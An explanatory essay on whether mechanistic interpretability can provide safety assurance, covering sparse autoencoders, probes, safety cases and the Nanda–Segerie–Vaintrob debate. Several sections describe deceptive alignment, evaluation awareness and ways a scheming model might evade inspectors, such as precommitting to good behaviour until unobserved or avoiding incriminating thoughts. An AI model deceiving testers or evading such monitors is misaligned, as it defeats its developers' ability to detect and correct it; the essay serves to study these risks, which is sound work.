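# The debate over how interpretability could make AI safe

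## What interpretability is and what it has been asked to prove

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are very large collections of numbers, arranged in layers, that turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that comes up most in debates about safety, tries to reverse-engineer the computations a trained network has learned. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this aim, at its most ambitious, as a complete specification of those computations, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (a program written for human readers).

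Much of the interest in interpretability comes from people who fear that advanced AI could do great harm and want better grounds for deciding whether to trust it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, says that progress promises "greater assurance over AI system behavior". Supporters and critics disagree about how much assurance interpretability can provide, and of what kind. Some have hoped for something close to a guarantee that a powerful system is safe. Others expect one useful check among several, and a few think the effort would do more good elsewhere.

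### Why a trained network is opaque to its makers

An ordinary program does what it does because a person wrote the steps. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Nobody at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, wrote the steps that its model Claude follows. Developers choose a network's general layout, feed it data and run a procedure that gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the outputs. The finished network has some method for solving its problems, but no one chose that method, and reading the developers' code will not reveal it.

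The method may also be one that no person would have picked. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. The same review mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Anyone who looked only at the answers could have concluded that such a model recognised fish, and not known that it might fail on a picture of a fish in the water.

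Researchers still do not understand neural networks as a whole, though they do not lack data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that they know every weight exactly, can repeat any computation and can change any number in it. David Bau, who studies the internals of networks at Northeastern University, contrasts this with studying brains in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. A neuroscientist may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can record billions of signals from an artificial network in minutes and then has to work out what they mean.

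### Parts and tools

Those signals are activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Each neuron, a small unit of the network, produces one activation. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a toy network with three neurons, in which texts about cats produce average activations of [0.8, 0, 0.35].

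Early researchers looked for neurons that each stood for a single concept. They found some in image models, such as a car detector that fired when a wheel detector fired below it. But most neurons responded to more than one concept, like one that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), an earlier post on the same blog, shows how two neurons could represent five concepts, each at one corner of a pentagon. Activations of (0.5, 0) mean "dog", for example, and (1, 0.5) mean "apple". However, two concepts active together can look like a third. If "heart" were at (0.5, 0.5), then "dog" and "heart" together would add up to "apple". Sharing neurons this way therefore works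 only when few concepts are active at once.

Superposition is a proposed explanation for "polysemantic" neurons, which appear to have several meanings. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the explanation from the neurons it tries to explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argues that the explanation was wrong for the classic image-model cases, some of which he helped to discover. He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes, though he calls his essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and told readers that it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already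 Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

If single neurons are the wrong unit, researchers need another, which they call a feature. A feature is a pattern in the activations that they take to stand for one concept, though the term has no agreed formal definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists don't observe directly but posit to explain what they do observe.

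The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first. It turns them into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then has to rebuild the original activations from that list alone. In symbols, if *a* is the set of activations,

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is a fixed direction from a large dictionary and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and pushes most of the *f*s to zero, in the hope that each direction left standing will match one concept. People, or another AI model, then read the texts that set off a given feature and give it a label. In an early experiment on a 512-neuron network one feature earned the label "God". Labels of this sort are guesses, and closer inspection showed that some such features also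 fire on text that is merely solemn, or on text with no visible connection.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one identifiable computation. In Amodei's example, a model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, and a model that had memorised the question and answer would give the same reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate two ways in which an explanation can fit a network. It may predict the same outputs, or it may also match the intermediate steps, and only the second kind shows how the network reached its answer.

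Researchers test a claim about the steps a model takes by changing those steps. In an experiment that Astral Codex Ten describes, Anthropic asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower and found the concept "France" active inside the model. When the researchers replaced it with "China", Claude gave China's currency instead.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a concept they have already chosen, such as deception. With sparse autoencoders, they instead start from the network and try to work out what its parts do. In the three-neuron toy example, a crude cat probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in [0.8, 0, 0.35] and adds the results. A text with activations [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores about 0.67 and one with [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08, so a threshold between the two separates cats from everything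 else. Probes are quick and take little compute. But they detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, so a high score does not show that the network uses the concept, and a probe trained on pet cats may miss the cats in a zoology paper.

A steering vector uses the same geometry to change a model's behaviour. Researchers add a direction to the activations, or subtract one, and observe the effect. For one day in May 2024, the public could talk to a version of Claude in which Anthropic had added a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction to the internal representation of every word. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, reports that this version brought up the bridge whatever the question.

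### Why good behaviour cannot settle the question

Most safety testing uses black-box methods, which work only with a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. A tester might give a model a chance to cheat and see whether it does. White-box methods, which include all the tools described above, read or change the model's weights or activations.

Black-box tests work well for faults that show up during testing. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it expects that to serve other goals later, is harder to detect. Suppose one model is always honest, another is honest whenever it recognises a test, and both pass the same thousand tests. Either model was equally likely to produce that record, so it doesn't change the odds of which one is being tested. Amodei compares the method to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The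 way the person answers may reveal something, but nobody would rely on it.

The argument holds only if the second model can tell a test from real work and never slips. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Anthropic suspected it in its Claude Mythos Preview model and, among other measures, wrote tests that were harder to recognise. Black-box testing therefore keeps some value against a deceptive model that makes mistakes, but looking inside models becomes more urgent as they get better at spotting tests. A model cannot act on a hidden plan unless something in its activations encodes that plan, though researchers may not be able to find and read it.

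### What assurance means

In aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, assurance means justified confidence that a system will not fail in a specified way, backed by evidence that people other than the builder can check. The failure must be specific enough to test for, as in "the model does not sabotage the code it writes for its developer" rather than "the model is safe." People also have to agree on a failure rate they will tolerate, because almost every machine fails sometimes. For a fault that would bring down an airliner, regulators look for odds of around one in a billion per flight hour.

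Showing by testing alone that a system rarely fails takes many tests. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of occasions, its chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 tests without a failure support, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate no higher than about one in a thousand, and a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests. This holds only if the tests resemble real use, and that assumption fails if a model behaves differently when tested.

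Engineers usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on tests, measurements or analysis. AI companies have begun to use safety cases too. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models from within the company, and said the work would complement its own safety cases. The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

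This partly meets the engineers' standard. The failure is identified as subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, but none of the four claims includes a rate. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, but OpenAI may ask it to black out confidential material, including evidence behind the conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

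### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When someone says that interpretability works, they may mean any of four things, and the evidence needed rises steeply from one to the next.

The most modest claim for interpretability is that looking inside a model can suggest hypotheses. Suppose a coding model starts passing its tests suspiciously often. A researcher notices that a feature labelled "concealment" is active whenever this happens, and checks the code for signs of tampering. Because the researcher relies on other evidence to decide whether the model tampered with anything, a wrong label wastes only an afternoon.

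A stronger claim is that interpretability can catch some faults. To support it, a tool has to detect real misbehaviour, ideally misbehaviour that easier methods missed. One confirmed catch is enough to establish the claim, but it doesn't show how much the tool missed.

To estimate how many faults remain, one needs to know how often the tool misses them. Software engineers have long measured this by planting faults on purpose. If a team plants 20 and a search finds 15, the search catches about 75 per cent. If the same search also finds six faults that nobody planted, there were probably about eight, and about two remain. This estimate assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is a large assumption when the fault is a hidden goal. A goal that developed over months of training may look very little like one that researchers inserted for an exercise. Still, assurance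 in the engineers' sense requires a numerical estimate to compare with a tolerable rate, so it cannot begin below this level.

The strongest claim made for interpretability is that it can show that no faults of a given kind remain. A search that finds nothing proves this only if it covered everything the network could do, including what its neurons do in combination. In *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Nanda gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but might, when it fires together with one that represents socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. Labelling each neuron correctly would not rule out such a plan.

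Confusing these claims misleads both supporters and critics of interpretability. Supporters may present finding a fault as progress towards a guarantee when the miss rate is unknown. Critics may show that interpretability won't provide a guarantee and conclude that its tools are useless, although a tool that catches one fault in three could be well worth running.

### Theories of impact, and a short chronology

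Catching a fault does not by itself make anyone safer. A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a reduction in risk. For a deception detector, the chain might be that the detector flags a model before release, the developer believes the warning and holds the model back, and no competitor releases something just as dangerous in the meantime. Only the first step is about interpretability. The forum post *How interpretability can be impactful* therefore begins its assessment of each proposed route with the route's mechanism and scale.

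Nanda's *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* collected 19 such arguments in March 2022, and much of the later dispute refers back to it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied in August 2023 with *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. Excitement over sparse autoencoders began that autumn, and Anthropic applied the technique to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues published their review of the field's unsolved problems, and that April Amodei set 2027 as Anthropic's target for interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems". In July Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he had given up hoping for full reverse engineering and saw the field as one useful tool among many. Later that year his *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described his team's turn to proxy tasks, which are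 measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for safety goals on future ones. Cammarata's essay of 15 October 2026 reopened the question of whether networks are as tangled as most of the field had believed. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, 2026).

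## Routes meant to end in a guarantee, with the objections and replies

Many of the uses for interpretability on Neel Nanda's March 2022 list are fairly modest. For example, researchers might find out why a model gave a bad answer, or show sceptics a real case of a problem that had been only theoretical. Nanda later said he had put the list together in one to three hours. He said it had 19 arguments, but Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who answered them point by point in 2023, counted 20.

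A few proposals, some on the list and some from other writers, would let a developer rule out a given kind of hidden danger in a model if they worked completely. The developer would audit the model for deception, inspect a complete list of its features, turn the whole network into a readable program, or find the model's goal and replace it. Nobody has fully carried out any of these proposals, so the dispute over them rests more on argument than on experiment.

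### Understanding a part and checking the whole

Much of the dispute depends on a distinction that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger draws in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Best-case transparency means understanding some part of a model that researchers have picked out. Worst-case transparency means being able to establish whether something exists anywhere in the model. A researcher who perfectly understands all but one of a model's components still lacks worst-case transparency.

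Safety mostly depends on how a model behaves in the worst case, so a developer wants to know that no part of the model is dangerous. Showing that one particular part is safe does little to establish this. Ruling out danger is hardest for deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that testers cannot stage. They would then have to recognise the potential for misbehaviour from the model's internals, without an input that triggers it.

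Hubinger also asks whether a tool still works once developers train on its readings. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this. Either the model has stopped caring, or it still cares and the tool no longer detects it. Hubinger calls a tool robust to training if developers can rule out the second outcome.

He combined these distinctions into eight levels, roughly in order of difficulty.

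| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the main parts of a finished model |
| 2 | Understand why those parts developed during training |
| 3 | Train on a tool's readings about a part and still trust the readings |
| 4 | Establish whether a property exists anywhere in a model that is not trying to evade the tools |
| 5 | Explain how such a property arose during training |
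| 6 | Reliably train such a property in or out |
| 7 | Detect deception, and how it developed, in a model that is trying to evade the tools |
| 8 | Train the deception out of that model |

In August 2023 Segerie judged, in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, that the field had reached level 2 and had already met negative results at level 4. Only levels 7 and 8 deal with deceptive models, so he concluded that auditing for deception was out of reach. He made that judgement three years ago, and Hubinger had warned that progress would not arrive one level at a time. The two men agree about the difficulty but draw different conclusions from it. Hubinger thought good transparency tools were the hardest thing to do without, and he believed that researchers could eventually build them.

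The gap between levels 4 and 7 matters more than the exact score. If a perfect level 4 tool finds nothing wrong with a model, either nothing is wrong or the model is deceptive and has evaded the tool, and researchers would need a level 7 tool to find out which. Hubinger saw a possible way around this at level 6, which he called precursor checking. Developers would look for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and train it out before deception could develop. This works only if deception does require it. Hubinger noted that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself, and so behave much like one that plans far ahead.

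### Auditing for deception

Nanda's list has three kinds of audit. In a general audit, developers check a finished model for misalignment, meaning goals that its makers did not intend, and release it only if they are confident that it is safe. In an audit of a training run, they check for misalignment early enough to stop before spending much money. The third kind checks only for deception, which Nanda considered "a much lower bar". He thought researchers might manage it just by looking at random pieces of a model and identifying the features and circuits there. It was his fallback in case interpretability turned out harder than he hoped. A small discussion group that rated the theories on the list placed the deception audit second and the general audit third.

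Three years later Amodei described something more ambitious, a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in the most advanced models. These include tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems by 2027, which is within that earlier period.

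These are claims about how often a tool would succeed, and Amodei says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing. If a model had ten faults and a scan found nine, the tenth might well be deception, because a deceptive model, unlike one that is bad at chemistry, has a reason to evade the scan. Amodei comes closest to promising a guarantee when he suggests that developers who could see inside a model might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks.

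Segerie doubts that looking at random pieces of a model would help much. Researchers have worked out a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that picks the right name to complete a sentence, and he can't see how knowing this would help anyone find deception. His objection is weaker if deception involves many circuits. Suppose inspectors examine a random 1 per cent of a model's circuits. If deception involves *k* circuits, their chance of seeing at least one of these is about 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 5 per cent for five circuits and 95 per cent for 300. They would also have to recognise what they were looking at. Random inspection could therefore catch some deceptive models, but it could never prove that a model isn't deceptive.

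Hubinger raises a deeper objection in a passage on monitoring that Segerie quotes. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do if it finds itself in a jungle. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it. It may have settled on doing what people want whenever someone is clearly supervising, because that is a good general way to gain influence. An inspector who searched it for thoughts of betrayal would correctly find none, but the model could still turn on its developers when the opportunity came.

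The argument has only two premises. An inspection can find a plan only if the model contains one at the time, and a deceptively aligned model need not contain one until it has some use for it. Its weights must differ somehow from an honest model's, since the two would act differently in some situation, but the difference may not look like deception to anyone who finds it. An audit of such a model before release would therefore fail even as partial detection, however good the tools. A monitor that kept reading the activations while the model worked would have a better chance, because a plan that took any working out would have to appear there before the model acted on it, though people might still not notice it in time.

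#### Could a model evade the inspectors?

In 2022 Nanda thought that a model would find it very hard to evade interpretability tools, because training rewards it for its outputs and gives it no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside. He compared this to sophisticated aliens reading his own mind. Even if he knew they were doing it, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools could not detect.

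Some members of his discussion group disagreed. They argued that a model that expects to be scanned might not need to disguise incriminating thoughts if it can avoid having them. It could make a habit of acting on ready-made conclusions without thinking them through. In rare moments when it was unobserved, it would prepare conclusions that lead to harmful actions later. Its activations would then contain nothing deceptive when it acted.

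Hubinger imagines a similar strategy, in which a model commits in advance to behaving well until something very strange happens, and only then reconsiders everything. It would not need to know how the inspectors' tools work or how its own activations represent its thoughts. He thinks people could learn to beat any lie detector that today's neuroscience could build, possibly just by reasoning about how it works. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because researchers have far better access to an artificial network than to a brain, but a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person does.

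Despite these objections, an interpretability tool would still catch a model that is bad at hiding its deception. Some members of Nanda's group therefore wanted to use such tools during training. A model presumably starts out bad at hiding deception before it gets good at it. If training penalises the deception that the tool detects at that early stage, the model may never learn to hide it well.

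Nanda suspected that training would break the tool first. Segerie makes the same point with a line from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training that penalises what a tool detects also rewards whatever the tool misses. Amodei's medical comparison fails here. He pictures developers using the scan as a doctor uses an MRI, to diagnose a disease, treat it and scan again to check whether the treatment worked. But if developers use the scan's results to adjust a model's training, the model's faults might become harder to see, which doesn't happen to a tumour when a doctor acts on a scan. Hubinger points out that a clean scan after such training gives no reason to believe that the deception has gone. The objection applies to partial detection as well as to guarantees, although it is much weaker if developers keep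 at least one tool out of training altogether.

Even a perfect audit might change little. Segerie quotes Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, who says that if an audit finds a model safe, the developer could have released it safely without the audit. Shah adds that if the audit finds that the model would kill everyone, a careful developer holds it back and a careless one builds something similar. Segerie also quotes Charlie Steiner, who says that a developer who finds a fault has to understand it well enough to fix it, because retraining without knowing what went wrong will probably produce the same fault. Segerie ranks these among his weaker points, and they concern what people do with an audit's result more than whether the result is right.

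### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. If the list were complete and correctly labeled, nothing in the model would escape inspection. Superposition is the obvious obstacle, because it prevents researchers from producing the list by going through the neurons one at a time. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note on the field's future goals, Chris Olah therefore treats solving superposition as the foundation for everything else. Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and did much to start the field, makes a modest claim about safety. He hopes that the work "can eventually contribute to safety", and also that it will reveal beautiful structure inside networks. Segerie thinks the note's plan for safety is enumerative safety with circuits in place of features.

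Segerie calls the strategy "doomed from the start" and says he is most confident in this part of his post. He also warns readers that he deliberately erred towards claims that are too strong.

Segerie's main argument starts from the premise that a feature is not dangerous in itself. Finding a feature that responds to guns does not show whether the model is inclined to violence or can just recognise a gun, as a safe model must in order to refuse to help somebody make one. He compares features to atoms, because knowing how dangerous each atom is reveals little about how dangerous the molecule they form will be.

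He adds that the properties people worry about belong to the whole system. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, probably draws on ordinary features for the date, the location and what the user wants. None of these would look suspicious on a list, and removing them would make the product worse. Some dangers also depend on things outside the network. Segerie borrows the example of a system that follows the rule "Consult a recipe book and take actions written in this book". Inspectors could understand that rule perfectly and still not know what the system would do, because the book specifies the actions.

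If these premises hold, a complete list of harmless-looking features does not show that a model is harmless, so enumeration alone cannot provide a guarantee. Features can still help detect some dangers, because a feature that isn't dangerous in itself can be informative in context. A feature for forged signatures means little on a list, but it means a lot if it is active while the model fills in somebody's tax return. The recipe book is a harder case, because somebody would have to read it to catch the danger.

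Segerie's remaining objections are about whether anyone could make the list. Researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. He also argues that if concepts share neurons, inspectors would have to check every set of neurons or, worse, every direction in the space of activations. A network with only 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² possible sets, a number with 155 digits.

Sparse autoencoders partly answer the complaint about numbers, because they replace an unmanageable number of possible directions with a dictionary of features that researchers can count. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. However, a dictionary of single features does not cover their combinations. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and even more groups of three. If danger can lie in a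 combination, as Segerie suggests with his example of atoms, inspectors have a shorter list to start from but still cannot check every combination.

Developers might be able to make a model safer by removing the features they dislike. In 2018, David Bau and colleagues did something similar with a network that generates pictures of churches. They marked the trees in the pictures, found the units most responsible for producing them and switched those units off, and the trees disappeared. Segerie objects that this method starts from a visible difference in the output, and that deception by definition produces none. He overstates this a little, since real deceivers slip up, and researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features without starting from a difference in behaviour. But Bau and colleagues could confirm that the trees were gone by checking the next picture, and nobody has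 an equally simple way to confirm that they have removed a hidden intention.

### Turning the network into a readable program

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the goal as a complete specification, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. It would include how features interact as well as a list of them. With such a specification, researchers could in principle examine a model the way engineers examine ordinary software.

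Segerie considers three forms the finished product could take and finds each unsatisfactory. The first is ordinary computer code with the same abilities as the network. He thinks anyone able to write modular code that matched GPT-4 would already have gone past human-level intelligence. People could also quickly improve code they can read, which could be dangerous. The second is an explanation in everyday language, but it is unclear whether that should cover each word the model writes, each sentence or each paragraph. The third is a map of what the model can do, such as write code or hack into computers. Developers would learn roughly the same things from it as they already do from ordinary tests.

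The last possibility is a diagram of circuits. Segerie's example is the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name. The analysis explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word, but not why those two names were the candidates. The circuit accounts for only one word from a small model, yet he thinks explaining all of it and the method behind it would take a three-hour video.

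A full account of a large model might be too long for anyone to understand. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. Someone who spent ten minutes on each of a million circuits would need more than 80 years of full-time work, and would then have to remember them all while considering how they interact. According to Segerie, Olah accepts that AI may have to automate the work. Nanda's list also includes this route. Developers would train a model of roughly human ability that they trust, and have it interpret more powerful ones. But a guarantee about the powerful model would then depend on a guarantee about its interpreter, which developers would have to obtain some other way. Segerie calls the scheme very speculative and does not want the survival of civilisation to depend on it.

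One reply is that Segerie asks for too much too early. The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented on Segerie's post that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Nanda later said that he largely agreed with Ngo's response and with one from Shah. This is a fair reason to do the research, but it does not show that the research will end in a guarantee. Nanda had given up on full reverse engineering by the time he spoke to Wiblin.

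Segerie's objections here only slightly weaken the case for partial detection, because a team that can explain one circuit in a hundred may still happen to explain one that matters.

### Finding the goal and changing it

The "retargeting the search" proposal would avoid most of this work. It assumes that a capable model has general machinery for working out how to reach a goal, and that the goal is stored separately. Researchers would find the goal and replace it with a better one. They could do this without understanding the machinery, just as a driver can change the destination in a satellite navigation system without knowing how it calculates a route.

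Segerie views this idea more favorably than any other route described here, and calls it "a promising quest". He likes that it doesn't require a full account of the model, and he cites research on steering a maze-solving network as an encouraging start. His doubts concern steering vectors, the most familiar tool for such changes. He isn't sure that they count as interpretability, or that they achieve much more than a well-written prompt. He also doesn't see how anyone could use them reliably against deception. If researchers took a deceptive model's activations on a joyful prompt, subtracted its activations on a sad one, and added the difference back in, they might only get a joyful deceptive model.

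As that example shows, a guarantee would require the model to have a goal that researchers can locate. They would have to be sure that they had found the real goal and not, say, the model's idea of what the developers want to hear, and that it was the only one. A deceptive model that kept its own goal somewhere else might treat the new goal as an instruction to follow only while somebody was watching. Hubinger's point about gold coins applies here too, because the obvious way to check whether the change has worked is to read the goal with the same tool that found it. Uncertainty matters less if the aim is only to make a model behave better, since researchers can measure an improvement in behaviour without knowing whether they have changed every goal.

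### Proving a negative

All four routes face the same difficulty. One clear case is enough to prove that a model plots against its developers, but proving that it never would requires ruling out such plots in every part of the network where one could arise and in every situation that could trigger one.

Suppose researchers have explained most of a network. In a simplified form, what the network computes from an input *x* is

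*M*(*x*) = *E*(*x*) + *R*(*x*)

where *E* is the part they can explain and *R* is the remainder. It sounds reassuring if *R* is small, but a remainder can be small on average and large on a few inputs. Imagine that the explanation accounts for what the model does on 99.9 per cent of inputs, and that the model does something terrible on one input in a million. One input in a thousand is unexplained, so the unexplained inputs outnumber the terrible ones by a thousand to one. The terrible behaviour could sit entirely inside the remainder and hardly affect its size.

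For a guarantee, researchers would have to know that the remainder stays harmless on every possible input. They would also have to study how it interacts with the rest of the network, because a tiny contribution at the wrong moment can change what the rest does, just as one missing "not" can reverse an instruction. Hubinger warns that deception could go undetected in the parts of a model that the tools do not reach, or in interactions among the parts they do reach. The explanations also have to be correct, because if researchers have mislabelled a feature, some of the remainder is inside *E*, where nobody is looking for it.

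Nanda once thought interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks it won't provide them, and one of his main reasons is that people can't understand enough of a model. He asks whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of it, or 99, or 99.99, before trusting it with something important, and thinks the level needed is far beyond current methods. He suspects that networks combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean structure, but he can't be sure.

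Because it is hard to prove a negative, a search for deception can't provide a guarantee, but it can still be useful. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and their tool detects half of all deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. With a tool that detects 99 per cent of deceptive models, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. Developers who don't know their tool's detection rate therefore can't say how much a clean result should reassure them.

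#### Running only the part people understand

One proposal is to switch off the part of a model that researchers don't understand. If they understood 99.9 per cent of the model, they could run only that part, and anything dangerous in the other 0.1 per cent would do no harm because it would never run. The reduced model might still be good enough to do safety research or to supervise less trusted models.

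This would be a real advance if it worked, because researchers would only have to prove that the part they kept was safe, and nothing about the part they failed to understand. Nanda doubts that what researchers currently call understanding is enough for that. When a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations, each feature has a strength as well as a label, and the exact strength can carry information that isn't in the label. A feature labelled "formal tone" might have a strength of 0.71 in most business letters and 0.72 in those that contain a certain code word. A person would interpret both as "formal", but a later part of the network could respond to the difference. The label may also be slightly wrong. Either way, the part that researchers thought they understood could still contain the hidden behaviour.

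Nanda concedes that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, and that he might then accept the proposal. He would still worry about what could emerge from many rules of thumb that each make sense separately. He also thinks there is a more than 0.1 per cent chance that a superintelligent system could smuggle something past people who believe they understand it. But his main concern is more practical. He doubts that researchers can get anywhere near 99.9 per cent, and if they can't, the part they could safely run might not be able to do much.

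### Possible in principle and present in practice

The objections so far have mostly shown that a network could contain something its inspectors would miss. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, Dmitry Vaintrob asks how likely a trained network is to contain such a thing.

Vaintrob accepts that, as cryptography implies, a network could hide deceptive behaviour so well that no inspector could find it. He says a fairly small deceptive AI, perhaps the size of GPT-3, could in principle defeat any friendly superhuman AI that would fit in the universe. But somebody would have to construct that network on purpose. Ordinary training adjusts weights a little at a time towards better answers, and he argues that the networks it can reach are a special class, much less cryptographic than the worst ones imaginable. He compares them to computer programs. No method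 can prove what every possible program will do, yet engineers regularly prove important facts about particular programs, including versions of the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

He has a similar answer to the objection that nobody could examine every feature. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand by studying its beams, without knowing how the atoms in the steel are arranged. Small-scale effects reach the large scale only through a few well-understood quantities, such as heat and strain. If neural networks have a similar separation between scales, and deception happens at the large scale, inspectors could ignore most of the detail. Perhaps only a handful of high-level behaviours are active for each word a model writes, and checking those for deception might take little work.

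The argument refutes the claim that interpretability cannot possibly work, which is all Vaintrob sets out to do. He says that a counterexample needs only a plausible assumption about the future under which the criticism fails, and he does not consider any of his stories more than 50 per cent likely. If a technique that relies on an unproven assumption happens to keep people safe, he writes, "that's still a win." It is a win for those people, but an engineer could not use the technique in a safety case without a reason to believe that the assumption holds.

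His point about trained networks also depends on how people train them. Training a network only to give good answers puts little pressure on it to develop hidden computation. Repeatedly correcting it whenever a tool detects something suspicious adds such pressure, for the reason Yudkowsky gave, so researchers cannot assume that networks trained in these two ways are equally easy to read.

Vaintrob is most persuaded by the criticism that there may be too little time. He thinks extremely strange and powerful AI will very likely arrive before researchers have even rough methods for tracking deception inside it. But he thinks the field is less far behind than many people believe, and he compares it to physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers kept finding new ways to probe the atom but did not yet know which of their discoveries were fundamental.

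## Arguments that the effort is misplaced or harmful, and the replies

Interpretability could work and still be a poor use of researchers' time. Suppose it let them catch one deceptive model in three. Another method might catch the same models with fewer resources, the research might help somebody build more dangerous models, or the researchers might have prevented more harm in a different job. Vaintrob's replies don't settle these questions, because he was answering people who thought interpretability could not work.

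### Other ways to do the same jobs

In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Segerie claims that whatever people want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He goes through Nanda's list item by item. Nanda hoped, for example, that AI companies would trust each other more if they could inspect each other's models. Segerie thinks a public statement on AI risk had already done more for cooperation than interpretability probably ever would. Nanda also thought people might come to expect a company to interpret a model before releasing it. Segerie answers "Evals, evals, evals", meaning tests of a model's behaviour. He cites an expert survey with 50 statements about what AI companies should do, none of which mentioned interpretability.

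Segerie would try to catch a model that is plotting something by reading what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. He doubted that a network could plan a takeover within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one word or piece of a word. He thought the first models capable of such a plan would probably have to write some of it down in English, where people could read it. Fabien Roger, who proposed this hypothesis, gave it a 20 per cent chance of being true, and Segerie put it nearer 60. Segerie also wanted developers to help make it true, for instance by training models to reason step by step.

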